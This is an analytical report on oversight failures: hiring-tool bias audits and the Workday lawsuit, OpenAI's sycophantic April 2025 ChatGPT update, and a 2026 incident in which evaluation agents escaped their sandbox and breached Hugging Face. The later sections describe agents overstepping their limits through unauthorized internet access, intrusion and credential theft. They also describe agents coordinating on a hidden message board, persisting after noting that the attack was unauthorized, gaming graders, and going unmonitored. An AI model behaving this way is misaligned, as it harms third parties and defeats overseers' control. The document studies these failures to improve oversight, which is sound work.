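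An employer can also rely on an audit of data pooled from many users of the same tool, even if little or none of that data is the employer's own. When there are too few real applicants, auditors may use test data instead. At least one auditor used a random-number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the audit provided no information about the tool.

The law is meant to be preventive, since it bans the use of any tool not audited in the past year. But three-quarters of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used records of real applicants, so the tool had already sorted those people before anyone measured the result. In that respect the audit is more like management review than testing before release.

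### Who complied, and who checked

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards employers of Cornell graduates, and because the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

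Outsiders cannot tell whether the 95 percent of employers without an audit were breaking the law, a condition that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Such an employer might not use a tool the law covers, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them.

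Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits from 31 organisations, including about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue). They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and all the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. Wright and colleagues had found only nine low ratios among 386. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53 percent if even one is low.

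The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's summary, 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The summary also compares two reviews of the same 32 companies' published audits, in which DCWP found one problem and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP's review therefore missed most of the potential problems even in the easiest cases, where companies had published something, and it did not cover employers that had published nothing.

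*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, reports that the helpline told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCI sells these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look into why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Those refusals matter more than the misrouted calls, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't call.

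DCWP has more resources now. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In October 2026 DCWP proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming technology. Levine's biggest settlement so far, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was about delivery workers' pay. It is too early to tell whether hiring software will get the same attention.

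Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers reacted to the law by giving up the tools, even without enforcement. That removes the software's bias but not necessarily the discrimination, since the human recruiters who take over may discriminate more, and nobody has to audit them.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at employers that used its platform. He and the plaintiffs who later joined him rely mainly on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking criterion can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group. Under federal law on race and sex discrimination, an employer can defend such a criterion by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business.

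Workday was not Mobley's employer or prospective employer, so the first dispute was whether he could sue it at all. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* explains that she based this on the allegation that employers had handed over screening applicants, traditionally their own job, to Workday's software. She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed claims of intentional discrimination. At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. Still, the agent theory fills a gap in Local Law 144, which does not cover vendors, because a court that accepts the theory can hold one company accountable for software that thousands of employers use.

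On 16 May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. This allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to notify potential members but did not decide whether the software discriminates. Anyone who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 when aged 40 or older could join until 7 March 2026, according to a notice from the lawyers, Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), and more than 15,000 people did.

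The case grew again on 22 June 2026, when Judge Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed even for applicants who lived and sought work elsewhere. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* say the argument for applying California law succeeded because the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday developed, trained and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she also let a disability claim proceed based on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Illness can cause such a gap, so a tool that marks people down for one may disadvantage disabled applicants even if it holds no data on disability.

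Workday denies the claims. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson says that customers control their own hiring and that the technology looks only at qualifications, not at traits such as race or age. The second point does not answer the proxy argument, because an employment gap or a graduation year can seem to be about qualifications and still reveal something about health or age.

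On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The plaintiffs challenge three features, which compare a CV with a job posting, measure how well an application fits the vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each of its more than 11,500 customers decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the members of the age collective.

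This is probably Workday's best argument, because a group action needs questions with a common answer. If the features worked differently at every employer, the question of whether the software disadvantaged older people may have thousands of answers. The plaintiffs need to show that the features had much the same effect wherever employers used them. If they fail, the 15,000 would have to sue one by one, and each would need statistical evidence that costs far more than most individual claims are worth. The hearing on the collective is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

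### The audit and the lawsuit compared

An audit can find bias without anyone suspecting it first. An analyst with the records of 2,000 applicants can find a gap that no single applicant could have seen, and can repeat the check every year. For race and sex, a properly enforced audit would almost certainly find a problem sooner than a court. Mobley's case covers applications going back to September 2020, and at the hearing nearly six and a half years later, the court will still be deciding whether the claimants can continue as a group. Other people will have filled the jobs long before then, and although a court can award money, it can't restore the lost years of work.

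The lawsuit covers age discrimination, which the audit leaves out. Age is the basis of the largest group in the case so far, yet an employer could have complied fully with Local Law 144 every year without producing any figures on it. A lawsuit also gives plaintiffs a chance to demand internal records, whereas readers of a published audit get only a summary, and it can lead to compensation or a changed product. In terms of coverage × detection × remediation, the city's law leaves coverage largely to the employer's judgement and requires no remediation.

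A lawsuit still has to start with someone suspecting bias, and crude bias is easier to suspect. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically screened out all older applicants. A fixed age limit is easy to prove once anyone sees it. A tool that lowers older people's chances by a quarter is harder to spot, because many of them still get job offers. Mobley suspected bias after a long run of rejections, and he may be right, but by the earlier calculation many people with equally long runs would be wrong to suspect it.

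### Whether publication discourages firms from looking

Wright and colleagues argue that the law gives employers a reason not to find out whether their software is biased. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 provides evidence to the EEOC and to anyone thinking of suing, and no "safe harbour" rule protects employers that disclose. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine from an agency that has rarely taken action, so a cautious lawyer may well recommend not publishing.

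The available evidence suggests that the law discourages employers from publishing audits more than from commissioning them. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with the good results in the published reports Wright and colleagues examined. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool. No one knows how many firms never commissioned an audit because they feared the result, and it would be very hard to find out.

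The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally protects communications between lawyer and client from disclosure to an opponent in a lawsuit. The employer can then find and fix faults in the tool, which may benefit applicants. But the public learns nothing from the review, and people the tool had already rejected get no new evidence.

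A published audit can provide limited evidence for either side in court. Plaintiffs can use a low ratio as initial evidence and as a guide to what to investigate. A defendant can cite a high ratio, though plaintiffs can weaken that defense by asking about missing data and the median. Pooled data is weak evidence about a single employer. It would be more useful against a vendor because it describes a tool's average effect across many customers, which is close to what the plaintiffs in the Workday case want to show for race and sex. Workday could reply, as it does now, that an average across thousands of different configurations describes none of them. The audits provide no evidence on age for either side.

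A safe harbour for employers that publish a bad audit result and then fix the tool would give them less reason to withhold such results. But it would protect employers at the expense of applicants the tool had already rejected, who might lose their legal claims just as they learned of them.

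## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: a fault that pre-release tests did not stop

OpenAI reviews each ChatGPT update before releasing it, whereas New York's audits mostly cover hiring tools that employers already use. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, passed OpenAI's review but flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model seeks the user's approval at the expense of honest or useful answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when a user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy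 cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained straight away. The company monitored the update for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have encountered the fault before the first repair.

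Much of the detection came from users who disliked the flattery and complained in public. People who enjoyed it, or believed it, had little reason to complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, report that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. An earlier warning came in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

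### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

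A simplified version with only two signals shows how this can happen:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With $w = 0.2$, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. With $w = 0.5$, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Training rewards the flattering answer once $w$ exceeds about 0.43, even though neither signal is faulty. Ratings carry useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

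The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI tests such changes separately, then combines them into one model and tests that too. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so only the tests on the combined model had much chance of exposing the fault.

### What each test measured

Engineers made many versions of the update and shortlisted a handful. The version they eventually released had the internal name HH. OpenAI's review process had these stages:

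| Stage | What it measured | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to prepared prompts, covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's stated values in conversation | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
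| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | The shortlisted versions had scored highest on safety and intelligence |
| Frontier-risk tests | Whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | No published result; only potentially frontier models need them |
| Red-teaming | Resistance to known harms, and any new risks | No published result; only frontier models and risky new products need it |
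| Small trial with users (an A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |

The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse of the model. Sycophancy may harm an ordinary user who asks for advice and gets too much agreement.

The user trial was weak for a different reason. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to judge the model after training it partly on them. A model trained to please users should do well in a trial of whether it pleases them, so the trial added little independent evidence. Two layers of oversight that use the same log have a similar problem, but here the trial shared its data with the training itself.

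None of the stages included a specific test for sycophancy, although people at OpenAI knew about the risk. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

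### Why the favourable numbers won

The update had good test results, but some expert testers had a bad feeling about it, and OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold it back. They released it, mainly because the users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and acknowledged that the testers had noticed a problem that its other measurements had missed.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that before the release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

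OpenAI also had a commercial incentive to favour HH. By April 2025 the product team had come to treat the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure, and HH improved it.

I suspect the bigger problem was that the testers had no agreed way to stop a release over the model's personality. They needed numbers to win the argument, and nobody was measuring the fault they had noticed.

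### Three ways preventive review fails

Review before release can fail because nobody tests for the fault, because the test misses it, or because someone notices it and is overruled. These failures correspond roughly to the three factors in coverage × detection × remediation. The company can address the first by adding a test, the second by improving the test it has, and the third by changing who can stop a release.

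OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Its general behaviour tests found little wrong with the faulty model, and users who encountered its flattery in a trial responded favourably. Managers then overruled the testers who had doubts.

Adding a sycophancy test might not have stopped the update. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination (stating false information as fact) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block releases. Managers could have treated a poor sycophancy score the same way. But giving experienced testers the power to delay releases might have stopped the update without any new test. They would also have delayed some harmless updates, though a week's delay seems acceptable for a change to a chatbot's personality.

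### What the post-mortem changed

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that account "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In the second account, OpenAI is unusually frank about the decision to release, but does not say who made it, how many people took part in the trial or how strongly they preferred HH.

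OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as reasons to block a release. It said it would block releases even on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, and even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

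The rollback did not fully fix the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Comparing each update only with the one before it can miss this kind of gradual change, because a slightly worse model becomes the standard for judging the next. GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025 and is now the subject of lawsuits over users' deaths.

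### Whether OpenAI tests later models for sycophancy

OpenAI did publish sycophancy results for GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) (a system card is a developer's public report on a model's safety tests) gives these scores on prepared conversations, where lower is better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
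| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early trials with real users, free users got sycophantic answers from the fast model 69 percent less often than from GPT-4o, and paying users got them 75 percent less often. Unlike the April trial, these trials measured sycophancy directly.

However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, compares this to people who learn to flatter less obviously, which makes their flattery more dangerous. The large drop is still good news for users, but a test that OpenAI hadn't trained on would be better evidence.

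Since then, OpenAI's published tests have moved towards related harms. For an update in October 2025, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created tests for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By May 2026 it was also using simulated users who hold long conversations with the model and adapt to its replies, which can expose problems that build up over many messages (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). However, neither that card's safety results nor those in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the default models released in August, include a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately, but outsiders can't tell from these cards whether the improvement of 2025 has lasted. The emotional-reliance score is a poor substitute, because a model can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

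Tests of the August 2026 release also conflicted, much as they had in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of answers that broke OpenAI's policies tripled, from 3.3 percent for the previous default model to 9.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the increase as statistically significant but released the model, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

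This was a better-informed decision than the one in 2025. The trial looked for harmful answers instead of counting approval, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI published the bad result. But a trial can easily miss a change in how often a rare harmful answer occurs. Suppose such an answer normally occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the new model triples the rate. A trial of 100,000 conversations would produce three on average, but about a fifth of the time it would produce one or none. OpenAI did not publish the size of its trial, so it is hard to judge how reassuring the result was.

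### What outside auditors would add

In all these cases OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers, using confidential information as well as public products. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and might gain business from the plan.

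The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, poor information security, and harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. The last kind would include much of the harm that sycophancy can do. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' policies only partly cover these harms, and that the main AI safety laws in California and New York don't cover them at all.

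Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a good result for one component can be misleading. In the April update, for example, each part looked fine separately.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors must take on trust. The costs are rough estimates. The dates are the group's forecasts from January 2026, and the last two depend on significant investment.

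| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and actual practice; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
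| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and relevant internal communications | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

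They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI (systems no more than a year behind the best) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

A level 1 audit would have caught the April fault only if the auditors had thought to test for sycophancy, and they might have overlooked it just as OpenAI did. A level 2 audit looks more promising because the auditors also read release checklists and records of escalated concerns, and interview safety and product staff. They could have noticed that OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no test for it, and that testers' doubts about behaviour carried no formal weight. OpenAI could then have fixed both problems before building HH.

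Auditors could also keep their own tests secret so that developers can't train models to pass them, though this may not always help. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI companies and customers and found that keeping tests private brought most scores closer to users' actual satisfaction but moved a few further away.

Independence is harder to secure, because the developer usually pays the auditor. Under the proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company, staff moving between auditor and developer would have a cooling-off period, and fees could not depend on the findings. An auditor who hopes for repeat business might still be lenient with a client, as the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard suggest. Brundage and colleagues therefore want new ways of paying auditors and an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's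 credentials.

### When the audited model changes

One objection to audits is that the model they describe will soon be different. Brundage and colleagues concede that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. GPT-5.5 Instant was the default for only three months, from May to August 2026, and OpenAI updated it twice in that time. A level 2 audit that began on the day of its release could easily have finished after OpenAI had replaced it.

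They propose varying how often different things are checked. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as safety culture and the rules for approving releases, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tests would track the model's behaviour continuously. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold.

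This deals with the objection fairly well for audits of companies. The weaknesses in OpenAI's release process predated HH, and a report on them would have remained useful through several updates. It works less well for certificates about a model's behaviour. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review, and the proposal relies partly on companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes. OpenAI thought the April update too subtle to announce, so it might not have warned an auditor either. Automated tests could have caught the problem without a warning, but only if someone had included one for sycophancy.

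## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: warnings seen but not escalated

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This failure was more serious than the ChatGPT update of April 2025. Before that update, testers' doubts had reached the managers who decided on the release, but the early warnings in 2026 did not reach anyone who both understood them and could act.

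Most of what outsiders know about the timing comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Like the Cruise reports, it is a company's account of its own failure, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability.

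The last column of this timeline counts from 11 July, when the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who learned of it | Days from breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | 46 before |
| 27 June | Security tool raises an alert about the evaluation | On-call responders | 14 before |
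| 5 July | Responders investigate a service outage and find that agents had taken over the server | Incident responders and their leaders | 6 before |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | Staff running them | 4 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unknown attacker | The public | 5 after |
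| 19 July | Security tool raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Incident responders | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach | Responders, then Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public | 10 after |

### Late May: a team sees the behaviour

OpenAI meant these agents to work separately, many of them without internet access. On 12 May one of them left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found notes like this and added their own, and the server gradually became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around that date an internal team noticed an agent using the board and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

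OpenAI has not named the team or described what the team did with the information, so it is hard to know exactly where the warning stopped. The company's general explanation is that this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety incident and security incident. In May the agents hadn't broken anything that people relied on. A security engineer might have seen the notes as a curiosity for researchers, and a researcher might have seen the internet access as a matter for security. OpenAI has since been writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and which teams must respond, so it was probably unclear in May who was responsible.

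The activity had even involved Hugging Face on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated project used strangers' credentials, which they had found in public, to create files on its platform. This was a fairly specific warning of the July breach, although OpenAI found no evidence connecting the two.

An earlier response might also have changed what the experimental model learned. The model trained during the weeks when the board and the internet access were available, and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that the more serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during the run. Closing the board in late May would have removed some of the opportunity to learn this behaviour. By July, closing it was no longer enough, because the agents built another.

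### 27 June: responders understand the alert and let the run continue

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the shared server. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

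This was the clearest missed opportunity, since the alert worked and the people who received it understood much of what was happening. OpenAI has not explained the advice, but the nature of the test probably had a lot to do with it. Models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour can look like evidence that the test is working. If nearly every run sets off such alerts, responders can hardly use them to tell a contained run from an escaping one. Responders needed to check whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets or OpenAI's own infrastructure. An attack on OpenAI's infrastructure should have been enough to stop the run, whatever the test was for.

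It is also unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves. OpenAI now lists "who can stop a run" among the points its response plan has to settle. The answer affects how to measure the detection delay, which ends only when someone able to act learns of the failure. If the on-call staff could stop the run, OpenAI detected the problem two weeks before the breach, and the rest of the delay was a decision. If only more senior people could stop it, and nobody told them, then by this definition OpenAI had not detected the problem at all.

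### 5 July: a repair without a full diagnosis

The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day, found the administrator-level takeover and took the server offline. By 6 July they had revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's maker about the flaw. This would have been a quick and competent response to an ordinary security fault.

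The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. On-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the team in May had seen it well before that. Rebuilding the server removed the problem but also happened to erase the board, and with it some of the evidence.

Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI fixed the server quickly but did not find out why its agents had attacked it. Cruise did nearly the opposite in 2023, when it diagnosed its technical failure but left its cars on the road.

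The test itself partly explained the agents' behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the July incident. Agents rarely gave up, and those that worked longest on a task were the most likely to look for help outside it. Someone who asked about the agents' motive on 5 July could have proposed removing the unsolved tasks, or at least limiting how long agents spent on them.

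That weekend was also the easiest time to act. On 27 June, responders would have had to interrupt a run in progress, but on 7 July the company only had to delay restarting.

### 11 to 20 July: the breach and its discovery

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these monitors covered many of the company's main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. The company had prioritised the uses it considered riskiest, so an employee's coding assistant was more likely to be monitored than an experimental model practising cyberattacks with reduced safeguards.

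Some agents recognised the problem but did not alert a person. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* gives METR's count of 1,200 agents sharing more than 70,000 notes and messages, with 700 agents taking part in the attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Others called the activity unethical and refused to join. The agents wrote their objections in reasoning logs that no misconduct monitor was checking, or on the board for other agents to read. Some models tried to fool the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

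People at OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the breach, and better sensors alone would not have ensured that those warnings were escalated. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, which the blogger thezvi wrote before the technical report came out, described "a total lack of oversight". That is close to the truth for the three days of the breach but too strong for the whole period.

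Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and used AI to detect it, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*. It published a notice on 16 July, five days after the first theft, without identifying OpenAI as the source. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's investigation eventually found the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, the two companies might have identified the source three days sooner by discussing it then.

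OpenAI discovered the breach partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which the company says played no part in the Hugging Face breach. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach. If the agents had been inactive after 13 July, OpenAI might not have learned of the breach until Hugging Face traced the server.

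From the first theft to this recognition took nine days. Measured from the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May, it took 55.

The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some of those agents ran on a different internal model and had found access keys that earlier agents left behind, so stopping the original model on 13 July would not by itself have prevented this.

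### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI published two accounts of the missed warnings on 26 August. The technical report concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter blog post says they "should have". The blog post is more candid, because it accepts that staff had enough information at the time and that the response was inadequate.

OpenAI also estimates when its newer monitoring would have raised an alarm. In August, it said this would have happened more than a day before the breach. It gave a more precise figure alongside OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, after replaying the recorded behaviour with its current monitors switched on. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the alarm in the replay came about 30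 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

Those two numbers are hard to reconcile with the technical report's timeline, in which agents reached the internet 76 hours before the first theft from Hugging Face. An alarm half an hour after that would have given three days' warning. The replay may start from a later escape, on the night of 9 July. If so, the alarm would still have come too late for another victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal, because agents had taken over that customer's application that morning.

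The estimate also covers only detection. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents, and 30 hours is enough time. But responders had 14 days after the June alert, and they let the run continue. The replay is therefore much stronger evidence for earlier detection than for prevention of the breach.

### The rules since the breach

OpenAI first expanded its monitoring. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model family, the requirement covers any use with tools. By late October, according to The Tribune, OpenAI was also monitoring all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and most work by models it rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. This closes the gap that hid the July breach.

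Besides the cases that its first-stage detectors flag, the system sends a random 5 percent of the remaining traffic to the second stage, Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports. This is a sensible precaution against unfamiliar misconduct. Suppose the first stage misses a new kind of misconduct completely. If it occurs in $n$ separate episodes, the chance that at least one reaches the second stage is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

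That is 5 percent for a single episode, 51 percent for 14 and over 99 percent for 100. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find widespread habits, such as using a message board, but a poor way to catch an agent that does something disastrous once. The second stage also has to recognise the misconduct.

The more important change may be that staff now have to justify continuing an evaluation after a serious alert. In June, the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the August rules, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

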